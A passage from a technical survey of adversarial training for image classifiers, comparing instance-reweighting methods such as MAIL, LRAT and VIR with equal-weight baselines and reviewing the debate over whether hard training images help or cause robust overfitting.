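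Wang and colleagues tried measuring the margin on the clean image and on the attacked one. With AT, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, at 44.25% and 44.10% respectively. With TRADES, the attacked-image version was more accurate, at 50.60% against 49.52%, and they used it in their main experiments.

They call the margin path-independent, which is true only in the sense that it doesn't depend on how the attack reached its final image. It still depends on where the attack ended. If PGD stalls before reaching the boundary, the margin stays positive and the image looks safer than it is. But unlike κ, the margin separates images that barely survive the attack from the safest ones.

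Like the logit gap, the probability margin depends on the scale of the logits. Wang and colleagues also tried margins between logits, but with these TRADES reached only 49.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.4 points lower than with probability margins. This may be because logit gaps cover a wider range than probabilities, so the same weight function would produce much more uneven weights.

### MAIL

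Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), turns the margin into a raw weight with the logistic function σ, which GAIRAT's researchers had also tried:

$$w_i = \sigma\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}_i - \beta)\big)$$

The offset β is the margin at which the raw weight equals one half, and the slope γ sets how quickly the weight falls as the margin grows. The algorithm then rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. The burn-in period lasts 74 epochs, until the learning rate first drops.

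MAIL-AT multiplies the cross-entropy on attacked images by these weights, with a slope of 10 and an offset of −0.5. MAIL-TRADES applies them to the robustness term of TRADES and leaves the clean loss unweighted, the reverse of GAIR-TRADES. Its slope is 2 and its offset 0. The table shows what each version does with a batch of three images:

| Margin under attack | MAIL-AT, raw weight | MAIL-AT, instance weight | MAIL-TRADES, raw weight | MAIL-TRADES, instance weight |
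|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| −0.4 | 0.27 | 2.93 | 0.69 | 1.46 |

MAIL-AT gives the misclassified image 98% of the total weight and the image exactly on the boundary only 2%, which is odd for a method meant to favour images near the boundary. Over the full range of margins, MAIL-AT's largest raw weight is more than three million times its smallest, whereas for MAIL-TRADES the ratio is about seven. Both methods use a better distance measure than GAIRAT, but only MAIL-TRADES has gentle weights, as MAIL-AT's are just as extreme as GAIRAT's.

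On a ResNet-18, MAIL-AT beats AT by 6.3 points under PGD-100 but loses to it by 2.7 under CW and 0.7 under AutoAttack, a milder form of GAIRAT's pattern. MAIL-TRADES beats TRADES under all three attacks, by 1.0 point under PGD-100, 0.6 under CW and 2.5 under AutoAttack. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains, since the largest is under AutoAttack, the strongest attack.

MAIL-AT is also sensitive to the attack used in training. It scored 44.22% under AutoAttack when trained with PGD on cross-entropy, 37.20% with CW and 32.10% with the attack from TRADES. Switching MAIL-TRADES from its own attack to PGD on cross-entropy lowered its score by only 0.7 points.

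The exact shape of the weight function seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues gave every image a weight of either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on which side of the offset it fell, MAIL-TRADES still scored 50.30%. But with a hinge function that gave some images no weight, it scored 43.40%. As printed, the hinge drops the vulnerable images and keeps the safe ones. If that isn't a sign error, the result shows that ignoring vulnerable images is harmful, but it doesn't show whether ignoring safe ones is.

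### LRAT

Gao and colleagues had argued that an image can be safe from one attack and vulnerable to another. Their method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), therefore attacks each image in several ways and weights each attacked version separately. For an image $x_i$ with $m$ attacked versions $\tilde{x}_{ij}$, the loss is

$$\Big[C - \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}\Big]_+ \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij} \, \ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_{ij}), y_i)$$

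where $[a]_+$ is $a$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ is a floor. If an image resists every attack so well that its weights add up to less than $C$, its clean version receives the shortfall, so no image drops out of training.

The experiments used two attacks, PGD and CW. The weight of each attacked version is

$$w = 2\sqrt{1 - V}$$

For PGD, $V$ is the probability of the true class. For CW, it is the same margin that MAIL uses. Suppose one image has a $V$ of 0.4 under PGD and 0.1 under CW. Its weights are 1.55 and 1.90, for a total of 3.45. A much safer image, with values of 0.95 and 0.92, gets weights of 0.45 and 0.57, for a total of 1.01. Vulnerable images therefore still count for more than safe ones, though by a ratio of about 3.4 here rather than thousands, even though Gao and colleagues describe LRAT as reweighting only within each image's set of versions.

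The floor $C$ is 0.1. Before any rescaling of the weights, it takes effect only if the network gives the true class a probability of more than about 99.9% under both attacks. In the ablation, adding the floor still raised LRAT's score under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 from 47.80% to 48.60%. Giving the shortfall to the PGD version of the image instead of the clean one raised it further to 48.90%.

AT scored 48.57% in the same experiments, so the floor mostly made up for the loss caused by the weights. LRAT beat AT by 1.9 points under PGD and 0.8 under CW, the two attacks it had trained on. Gao and colleagues didn't test equal weights on the same pair, so some of that gain could come from training on two attacks at once rather than from the weights. They acknowledged that the improvement under AutoAttack was minor and advised training with several attacks that work in different ways.

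### Exponential weights and the non-uniform attacker

The margin was not new in 2021. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, had already weighted each image's loss by

$$w_i = e^{-\alpha \, \mathrm{PM}_i}$$

With α = 2, margins of 0.6, 0 and −0.4 give raw weights of 0.30, 1 and 2.23. With α = 0.1, they give 0.94, 1 and 1.04, so the examples are weighted almost equally.

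The same weight enters the attack used in training, which maximises the weighted loss. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x (w\ell) = w\,\big(\nabla_x \ell - \alpha \, \ell \, \nabla_x \mathrm{PM}\big)$$

The leading factor $w$ has no effect on PGD, as in the logit-scaling attack. The remaining terms are the usual cross-entropy gradient and a push towards a smaller margin, so the attack partly resembles CW.

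Unlike the others, Zeng and colleagues aimed for robustness against an attacker who picks vulnerable images more often than safe ones, so they measured accuracy with each test image weighted by its vulnerability. By this measure with α = 2, the robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 falls from 53.38% to 19.78%, while their method scores 23.62%. The fall is largely built into the measure, because misclassified images have the lowest margins and therefore the largest weights. For example, if one image is classified correctly with a margin of 0.6 and another is misclassified with a margin of −0.4, ordinary accuracy is 50% and weighted accuracy is 12%, although the network makes the same single error in both cases.

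The paper's strongest test of ordinary robust accuracy was PGD-100 on a margin loss, and the results appear to come from single runs. AT scored 45.65%, and adding the weights with α = 0.1 gave 45.62%. The largest gain came from adding the weights to TRADES with α = 0.1, which raised its score from 49.49% to 50.31% even though these weights barely differed from 1. With α = 2 the score fell to 48.93%, although both settings had beaten TRADES by 0.7 points under PGD-20 on cross-entropy.

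### Vulnerability-aware reweighting

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues combined two measures in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023). One is how unsure the network is about the clean image, and the other is how far the attack moves its prediction:

$$w_i = \alpha \, e^{-\gamma p_y(x_i)} \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i) \,\|\, p(\tilde{x}_i)\big) + \beta$$

The constant β keeps every weight above a minimum. The method, VIR for short, has a version for AT (α = 7, γ = 10, β = 0.007) and one for TRADES (α = 8, γ = 3, β = 1.6). Both begin weighting at epoch 76 of 115. For a safe image with a clean probability of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.1, the weight is 0.007 under VIR-AT and 1.65 under VIR-TRADES. For a vulnerable image with values of 0.3 and 0.5, the weights are 0.18 and 3.23. The vulnerable image therefore gets about 26 times the weight of the safe one under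 VIR-AT, but only about twice the weight under VIR-TRADES.

Removing the floor on the weights in VIR-AT, on a ResNet-18, raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 56.42% to 57.20% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.21% to 47.32%. LRAT without a floor was likewise half a point better under PGD and 0.8 points worse under AutoAttack. Anyone who tunes such weights by PGD accuracy, as Gao and colleagues did, will tend to make them too extreme.

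VIR needs both measures. Weighting AT by the clean probability alone lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 47.92% to 45.48%, and weighting by the divergence alone barely changed it (47.95%).

The published algorithm doesn't rescale the weights to average 1, which complicates the comparison with unweighted training. In VIR-AT, even the vulnerable image above loses four-fifths of its influence at epoch 76. This resembles a further cut in the learning rate, which could itself limit robust overfitting. In VIR-TRADES, the missing rescaling instead increases the penalty on unstable predictions for every image. The robustness term has a factor of 5 and every weight is at least 1.6, so each image's penalty has a factor of at least 8, while the TRADES baseline used 4 on the ResNet-18 and 6 on the Wide ResNet. A higher penalty raises robust accuracy in ordinary TRADES too.

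### Against equal weights

The table compares each method with its own unweighted baseline on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack is in %, with the reported standard deviation, and the last two columns give the change in percentage points. The Wide ResNets are WRN-32-10 for MAIL and LRAT, and WRN-34-10 for VIR.

| Method and network | AutoAttack, equal weights | AutoAttack, weighted | Change, AutoAttack | Change, natural |
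|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-AT, ResNet-18 | 44.90 ± 0.53 | 44.22 ± 0.21 | −0.68 | −0.34 |
| MAIL-AT, Wide ResNet | 48.46 ± 0.46 | 47.10 ± 0.22 | −1.36 | −2.97 |
| LRAT, ResNet-18 | 48.57 ± 0.11 | 48.60 ± 0.20 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| LRAT, Wide ResNet | 46.21 ± 0.14 | 46.13 ± 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| VIR-AT, ResNet-18 | 47.92 ± 0.35 | 48.21 ± 0.08 | +0.29 | +0.47 |
| VIR-AT, Wide ResNet | 51.90 ± 0.28 | 51.94 ± 0.22 | +0.04 | +0.96 |
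| MAIL-TRADES, ResNet-18 | 48.10 ± 0.26 | 50.60 ± 0.22 | +2.50 | −2.16 |
| MAIL-TRADES, Wide ResNet | 53.40 ± 0.37 | 53.90 ± 0.22 | +0.50 | −2.36 |
| LRAT-TRADES, ResNet-18 | 48.15 ± 0.12 | 48.24 ± 0.19 | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| LRAT-TRADES, Wide ResNet | 52.14 ± 0.12 | 52.17 ± 0.14 | +0.03 | −0.22 |
| VIR-TRADES, ResNet-18 | 48.32 ± 0.19 | 51.03 ± 0.16 | +2.71 | −1.53 |
| VIR-TRADES, Wide ResNet | 53.09 ± 0.18 | 54.55 ± 0.26 | +1.46 | −0.25 |

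The largest gain with AT is 0.29 points, smaller than the baseline's spread. MAIL-AT's drop on the Wide ResNet is well outside the spread. LRAT makes no measurable difference with either loss. Its reported spread seems to come from testing the same trained network five times, so the variation between training runs is probably larger. The best evidence for weighting AT is VIR-AT's result on the Wide ResNet, where it gains a point of natural accuracy without losing robustness.

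MAIL-TRADES gains 2.5 points on the ResNet-18, about ten times the spread between runs, so chance can't explain the gain. On the Wide ResNet, the gain is half a point, between two and three standard errors over five runs, which is suggestive at best.

However, the spread between runs captures only part of the uncertainty. Three papers report accuracies of 44.90%, 47.92% and 48.57% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with AT on CIFAR-10. These baselines differ by up to 3.7 points, more than any gain in the table. A method can therefore appear to improve on AT by several points just because it is compared with a weak baseline copied from another paper. The MAIL-AT results that Fakorede and colleagues list for a WRN-34-10 are identical, including the spreads, to those of Wang and colleagues for a WRN-32-10, so they were probably copied rather than measured independently.

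It is less clear how much of the TRADES gains comes from favouring the right images. MAIL-TRADES keeps its average weight at 1, but vulnerable images have both larger weights and larger penalties, so the total penalty still rises. If two images have penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the average penalty rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The increase is much larger with VIR-TRADES. Both methods may therefore be partly moving TRADES along its usual trade-off between natural and robust accuracy, which is consistent with the last column of the table. The results lack a control for this, which would be TRADES with equal weights and a higher penalty, tuned to the same natural accuracy.

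A rough substitute is the ResNet-18 that Addepalli and colleagues trained with TRADES, which had 80.53% natural accuracy and 49.63% accuracy under GAMA, an attack about as strong as AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES are 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points more robust, with higher natural accuracy. The training settings differ, but the comparison is consistent with a real benefit of about one point.

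Results on the other data sets are mixed. On SVHN, MAIL-TRADES gains 3.4 points under AutoAttack but loses 4.0 points of natural accuracy, while VIR-TRADES gains 4.4 and loses 2.9. On CIFAR-100, MAIL-TRADES gains nothing under AutoAttack and VIR-TRADES gains 1.4 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, VIR-TRADES gains 1.9 points and its natural accuracy also rises by 2.1, so the improvement can't come from trading natural accuracy for robustness. Plain AT was nearly as robust there, however, at 18.06% against 18.68% for VIR-TRADES. MAIL-AT falls behind AT by 5.5 points on SVHN and 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

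A plausible reason why weights work better with TRADES than with AT is that MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES weight only the robustness term and keep every image's full clean loss. Training therefore always pushes the network to classify the easy images confidently, whereas in weighted AT an image with a tiny weight has almost no influence.

### The leaderboard, data and model size

The most robust CIFAR-10 models rank highest for reasons other than reweighting. In the May 2026 *RobustBench* table, from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the top entry has 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which used TRADES to train a very large Wide ResNet on a huge set of equally weighted generated images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026.

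None of the top ten entries introduces an instance weight or a curriculum. Several combine or adjust already trained networks. The ninth, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, comes closest to reweighting. It uses class averages to change how much each gap between logits counts in the TRADES penalty, and scores 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for an unmodified recipe on the same architecture.

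The methods from this literature appear further down:

- *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, which puts most effort into images with small margins, is 18th at 63.89%.
- GAIRAT is 34th at 59.64%, measured at a radius of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.
- The radius ramp of Addepalli and colleagues is 38th at 58.04%.
- Friendly training is 61st at 53.51%. Its natural accuracy suggests that this is the version combined with TRADES, which is 64th at 53.08%.
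- Progressive hardening is 70th at 50.72%, and MMA training is 75th, the last of the robust models.

These ranks mix differences in method with differences in data and network size. Pairs of entries that differ mainly in one respect are more informative (AutoAttack, in %):

| Change | Network | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add extra real images | WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 65.87 | 8.73 |
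| Use better generated images | WRN-70-16 | 66.10 | 70.69 | 4.59 |
| Enlarge the network | ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 | 58.50 | 63.38 | 4.88 |
| Enlarge the network | WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 67.31 | 70.69 | 3.38 |
| Enlarge the network | WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16 | 71.59 | 73.71 | 2.12 |
| Average the parameters over training | WRN-34-R | 61.56 | 62.54 | 0.98 |
| Add GAIRAT's weights | WRN-28-10 | 59.53 | 59.64 | 0.11 |

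The second row and the last compare models from different papers, so other settings changed too. Even so, the gain from more data is several times the best gain from weighting. More data also raises natural accuracy, from 85.29% to 91.10% in the first row, whereas MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES lowered it on CIFAR-10. Weight averaging takes almost no extra computation and adds about as much as MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES do after the rough correction for the trade-off.

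Extra data can make up for a small network. MemLoss, which Mahdi and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses an instance weight and reached 49.79% on a ResNet-18 without extra data. In 2021, a network of about the same size had reached 58.50% with equal weights and 100 million generated images.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as scale increased, partly because some attacked images at this radius also fool people. Adding generated images also helps less when their quality is poor.

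The leaderboard is a weak guide to the newest recipes. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list held 98 robust models in July 2026, the latest from 2024. The absence of example weights near the top also doesn't prove that they wouldn't help there, because few groups have the compute to train the largest networks, and those that do have mostly used it for more data and larger models.

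Fakorede and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether weights still help when data is plentiful. They trained a WRN-28-10 on 20 million generated images for 400 epochs, with and without VIR. Under AutoAttack, the weights raised AT from 62.42% to 62.95% and TRADES from 63.03% to 64.31%, with spreads of less than 0.2. Natural accuracy rose by 1.1 points with AT and fell by 0.6 with TRADES. The gain for TRADES is about half of what VIR achieved on the ResNet-18 without extra data, and the question about the higher penalty applies here too. They followed the recipe from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which reaches 67.31% with the same architecture and equal weights, probably because of much longer training.

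## 2021 to 2026: the dispute over whether hard examples help or harm

GAIRAT and its successors give extra weight to images on which an attack easily fools the network. From 2021, several groups argued that networks should learn less from many of these images, because fitting them causes robust overfitting. Another group blamed images with a small loss. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "hard". The remedies that work best change the labels of hard images rather than their weights.

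### Training on the easiest and hardest images

Chen Liu, who had led the 2020 study of radius schedules, turned next to the training images themselves. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, averaged each image's loss under attack over all training epochs. They then converted this average $\bar{\ell}$ into a rank:

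$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{\ell}(x) < \bar{\ell}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(\bar{\ell}(x) = \bar{\ell}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly chosen training image. An image with a $d$ of 0.9 had a lower average loss than about 90% of the training set, so the hardest images have values near 0 and the easiest near 1. The ranking depends mainly on the data and the attack, and hardly at all on the network or the length of training. The easiest images in a CIFAR-10 class look very alike, while the hardest vary much more, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled.

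Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, using either the easiest images, random ones or the hardest. When they trained with PGD at a radius of 8/255, the network trained on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, and the one trained on random images showed the usual amount. Training on the hardest images failed, with even more severe overfitting. The choice of subset mattered much less when they trained on clean or FGSM images, so the problem seems specific to training against a strong attack.

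They also trained on the whole data set and tracked ten groups of images, sorted by difficulty. Early in training, the loss fell fastest for the easiest group. Late in training, it fell fastest for the hard groups, while the error on attacked test images rose. The timing suggests that fitting hard images may cause this rise, but many other things change when the learning rate drops.

In another experiment, they enlarged the training set step by step, starting with the easiest images, and found that the additional data helped, but only with early stopping. This counts against simply discarding hard images, which seem useful until the network starts to memorise them.

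### A theorem on hard training data

Liu and colleagues also analysed logistic regression, which separates two classes with a linear rule. In their model, the images of the two classes are centred at $r\eta$ and $-r\eta$, where $\eta$ is a direction of length 1, and random noise spreads them out. A small $r$ makes the classes overlap more, so the images are harder. If all the training images have separation $r_l$, the robust test error is

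$$\sum_k p_k \, \Phi\big(r_k \, g(r_l) - \epsilon\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of test images with separation $r_k$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The function $g(r_l)$ is the cosine of the angle between the direction that the classifier learns and the true direction $\eta$. It increases with $r_l$, because noise has more influence on the learned direction when the training classes are close together.

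Suppose the test images have a separation of 3, and $g$ is 0.9 after training on easy images and 0.6 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 0.3% and 3.6%, respectively. With an attack of radius 1, they are 4.5% and 21.2%. The attack widens the gap from about 3 points to 17, and Liu and colleagues proved that the gap always grows with the radius.

The theorem compares training sets of equal size that each contain a single level of difficulty. It doesn't cover adding hard images to easy ones, which is the choice people face in practice. An earlier step in the proof shows that adversarial and ordinary training converge to the same direction in this model, so the radius matters only at test time. The theorem therefore can't explain why adversarial training in particular overfits.

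For nonlinear networks, they proved a lower bound on how sharply the output can change with the input. The bound rises with the difficulty of the training images and with the radius. They then estimated an upper bound on this sensitivity for their ResNet-18 networks. At a radius of 8/255, the estimate was 39 times as high after training on the 10,000 hardest images as on the 10,000 easiest. Such estimates can be far above the true values, but the ordering was the same at every radius they tried.

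### Methods that avoid or stress hard images

Liu and colleagues then looked at existing methods and found that instance adaptive adversarial training gives hard images a smaller radius. Self-adaptive training, a 2020 method that mixes each label with the network's own past predictions, gives hard images targets that are much easier to fit. Both methods reduce robust overfitting. GAIRAT gives hard images larger weights, and Liu and colleagues took its failure under stronger attacks as further support for their view. This argument is weak, because GAIRAT may have failed because it neglects easy images.

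They tested two remedies of their own in a fast form of adversarial training, which takes one PGD step from the change stored in the previous epoch. One remedy weights each image by the probability that the network gives its true class under attack, so hard images count for less. The other replaces the label with

$$t = \beta \, \mathbf{1}_y + (1-\beta) \, \tilde{t}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_y$ gives the true class a probability of 1 and $\tilde{t}$ is a running average of the network's predictions on the attacked image. On a Wide ResNet, the weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack from a published 44.48% to 46.15%, and the softer targets raised it to 51.17%.

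They also fine-tuned a trained Wide ResNet on extra images. After five epochs, AT reached 55.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and their method reached 56.99%. Their version combined the weights with a TRADES-style penalty, so the weights may account for only part of the gain.

### Labels that are too confident

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained a WRN-28-10 against PGD on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. With TRADES, the network still reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, which it could do only by memorising them. Networks of this size therefore have the capacity to fit attacked images with any labels, contrary to the argument behind GAIRAT.

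AT failed to learn the random labels under every setting Dong and colleagues tried. Its gradient changed abruptly with small changes in the parameters, whereas TRADES could first memorise the clean images through its clean loss. When they started AT with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss, it learned the random labels too. A curriculum can therefore make training succeed where it would otherwise fail, even when the labels are random.

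They blamed robust overfitting on memorising one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Like Cheng and colleagues, they argued that the attacked version of an image near the decision boundary needs a less certain label, even if the original is labelled correctly.

Two observations fit this explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur at small radii, where attacked images stay close to the originals. The hard images were also largely the same for two networks trained from different random starts. The two sets of losses had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85, which means that the same image was harder for both networks in about 92% of pairs. This consistency shows that difficulty comes from the data, but not that confident labels cause the harm.

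Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each clean image. The loss then includes a penalty on the squared difference between this average and the prediction on the attacked image. Easy images still approach their one-hot labels, while the penalty keeps the network from becoming certain about hard ones. The table compares it with other remedies on a ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10, 8/255, all figures in %):

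| Training | Natural, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 83.75 | 47.74 | 41.84 |
| AT with uniform label smoothing | 82.68 | 49.02 | 44.39 |
| Co-teaching | 81.94 | 49.60 | 48.49 |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81 | 50.21 | 49.73 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.84 | 50.42 | 49.83 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35 | 50.59 | 49.62 |

Temporal ensembling gains 2.9 points over AT even when both stop at their best checkpoints, so it does more than early stopping. Compared with the distillation method, which trains on other networks' predictions and averages the parameters, it gains only 0.2 points and loses 2.5 points of natural accuracy. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks the images with the smallest losses for the other. It therefore drops images with large losses, and cuts the fall in accuracy from 5.9 points to 1.1.

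### The case against small-loss images

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained networks at radii from 0 to 10/255 and found robust overfitting only at the larger ones. Almost all training images had small losses under attack at small radii, while at large radii some losses were small and others large. To test whether the small-loss or large-loss images caused the overfitting, they removed each group in turn while training at 8/255.

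Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images at about epoch 100, just before overfitting normally starts, and robust test accuracy still fell clearly. When they removed small-loss images from the beginning of training instead, the fall disappeared. They concluded that robust overfitting comes from images on which the attack has become too weak to challenge the network.

The two removals differ in timing as well as in the images they remove. Yu and colleagues waited until epoch 100 to remove large-loss images because removing them earlier would make training unstable. They also split the small-loss images into those that already had small losses before epoch 100 and those whose losses became small later. The second group caused most of the overfitting.

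### MLCAT

Discarding images shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues raised the loss of small-loss images instead. Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) treats each batch as follows:

1. Attack every image as usual and compute its loss.
2. Leave the loss unchanged if it is at least $\ell_{\min}$.
3. Otherwise, apply an adjustment that raises it.
4. Average the losses and update the network.

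For CIFAR-10, $\ell_{\min}$ is 1.5, so an image counts as small-loss if the network assigns its true class a probability above $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%. The network still misclassifies many of these images under attack.

One version, loss scaling, multiplies the loss of these images by $\ell_{\min}/\ell$, with the factor held constant in the gradient. The other, weight perturbation, moves the network's parameters a short distance in the direction

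$$v \propto \nabla_\theta \sum_{\ell_i \le \ell_{\min}} \ell_i$$

and computes the losses of the small-loss images there. This is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) aimed at selected images. The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much the choice matters (all figures in %):

| Network | Training | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
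| ResNet-18 | Loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| ResNet-18 | Weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| WRN-34-10 | AT | 55.57 | 47.37 | 52.13 | 46.09 |
| WRN-34-10 | Loss scaling | 64.73 | 63.94 | 35.00 | 34.51 |
| WRN-34-10 | Weight perturbation | 62.50 | 61.91 | 54.65 | 54.56 |

Both versions nearly eliminate the gap between the best and last checkpoints. But under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 trained with loss scaling is almost 20 points less robust than the one trained with AT. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the weakness that the logit-scaling attack exploits, and justified the method as a test of what causes overfitting rather than as a useful defence. It is a poor test, though, because a network with so little real robustness has less to lose through overfitting.

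Loss scaling fails under AutoAttack in much the same way as GAIRAT, although it favours the easiest images and GAIRAT favours hard ones. If an attacked image's true class has a probability of 0.99, the ordinary gradient with respect to that class's score has a magnitude of 0.01, which loss scaling multiplies by 149 to give 1.49. A very hard image, with a probability of 0.05, keeps its ordinary gradient magnitude of 0.95. GAIRAT's failure is therefore poor evidence that emphasising hard images in particular is the problem.

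Weight perturbation improves accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 to 2.7 points at the best checkpoints. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from choosing small-loss images, because the main comparison leaves out ordinary AWP. Addepalli and colleagues combined AWP with TRADES on a ResNet-18 and got 50.06% accuracy under a similarly strong attack, close to MLCAT's 50.70%. Raising the threshold beyond 1.5 lowered robust accuracy and eventually made training collapse, which is evidence for the threshold.

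### Why attacks affect hard images more

The most recent study returns to blaming hard images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, first explained why an attack should widen the gap between hard and easy images. In a linear two-class model, let an image's score be its distance from the boundary, and let the attack lower every score by 1. The size of the gradient at score $s$ is proportional to $1 - \sigma(s)$, where σ is the logistic function:

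| Score before attack | Gradient before | Gradient after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 4 (easy) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The attack moves both images by the same amount, but the easy one stays where the curve is nearly flat. Lee and colleagues proved that, within limits, the gap between the two gradients grows with the radius if the hard image starts on the correct side of the boundary. An image at −4 already has a gradient of 0.98, which the attack can hardly raise, so the theorem doesn't apply to badly misclassified or mislabelled images.

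Measurements on CIFAR-10 agreed with the theorem. Lee and colleagues ranked the images by how often the network misclassified them during training. As the training radius rose from 0 to 8/255, the average error grew substantially on the 10,000 hardest images but barely changed on the 10,000 easiest. After the first cut in the learning rate, accuracy under attack rose on the hard images as robust test accuracy fell, which matches what Liu and colleagues had seen.

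### What hard images contribute

Lee and colleagues then removed 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, and compared the results on a WRN-28-10 (all figures in %):

| Training images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing hard images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered natural accuracy by 2.5. Removing easy images lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points and left natural accuracy unchanged. The benefit from removing hard images peaked when about a fifth of the training set was removed, and it shrank at smaller perturbation radii. Easy images therefore matter in adversarial training, contrary to the reasoning behind GAIRAT.

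In another test, networks trained with the 5,000 hardest images eventually classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while networks trained without them classified about 0% correctly. The easiest 5,000 images showed no such gap. Lee and colleagues took this as evidence that networks fit hard images only by memorising them. Part of the gap is to be expected, because they selected as hard the images that networks usually get wrong.

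They also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Natural accuracy fell but robust accuracy hardly changed, so the correct labels of these images contributed almost nothing to robustness. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images lowered both natural and robust accuracy.

Their theoretical account assumes that hard images contain no features that survive an attack, only fragile ones and a feature unique to the training image. From this they prove that adding hard images always lowers robust accuracy. The proof depends almost entirely on that assumption, and real images don't divide so neatly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this when they move on to a graded measure of difficulty.

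### Difficulty-proportional label smoothing

Since the best number of images to remove depends on the data set and the radius, Lee and colleagues kept every image and softened the labels of the hard ones. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), counts how often the network misclassifies each clean image in the first 90 epochs. It rescales the counts to difficulties $s_i$ between 0 and 1, then gives the true class a probability of

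$$q_i = 1 - (1 - \lambda)\, s_i$$

and splits the rest equally among the other classes. If λ is 0.7, the hardest image has a label that gives its true class 70% and each of the nine others 3.3%. An image with a difficulty of 0.1 has a true-class probability of 97%, and the easiest image keeps its one-hot label.

The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under adaptive auto attack (A³), a strong automatic attack. Pruning removes the hardest tenth of the images. Uniform smoothing softens every label by the same amount, which is the average that DPLS uses. STL-10 is a small set of object photographs.

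| Data set and loss | Unchanged | Pruning | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AT | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08 | 54.64 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100, AT | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05 | 29.01 | 27.83 | 29.68 |
| SVHN, AT | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46 | 47.79 | 46.37 | 49.05 |
| STL-10, AT | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |
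| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16 | 34.91 | 33.99 | 36.06 |

DPLS has the highest robust accuracy in every row, and natural accuracy never falls by more than 0.8 points. Uniform smoothing does little or nothing, so the gain depends on which labels the method softens. The CIFAR-10 baseline is also fair, at about a point above the AutoAttack results that other groups got for AT on the same architecture. DPLS improves on that baseline by 2.2 points, a much larger gain than any the margin-based weights achieved with AT.

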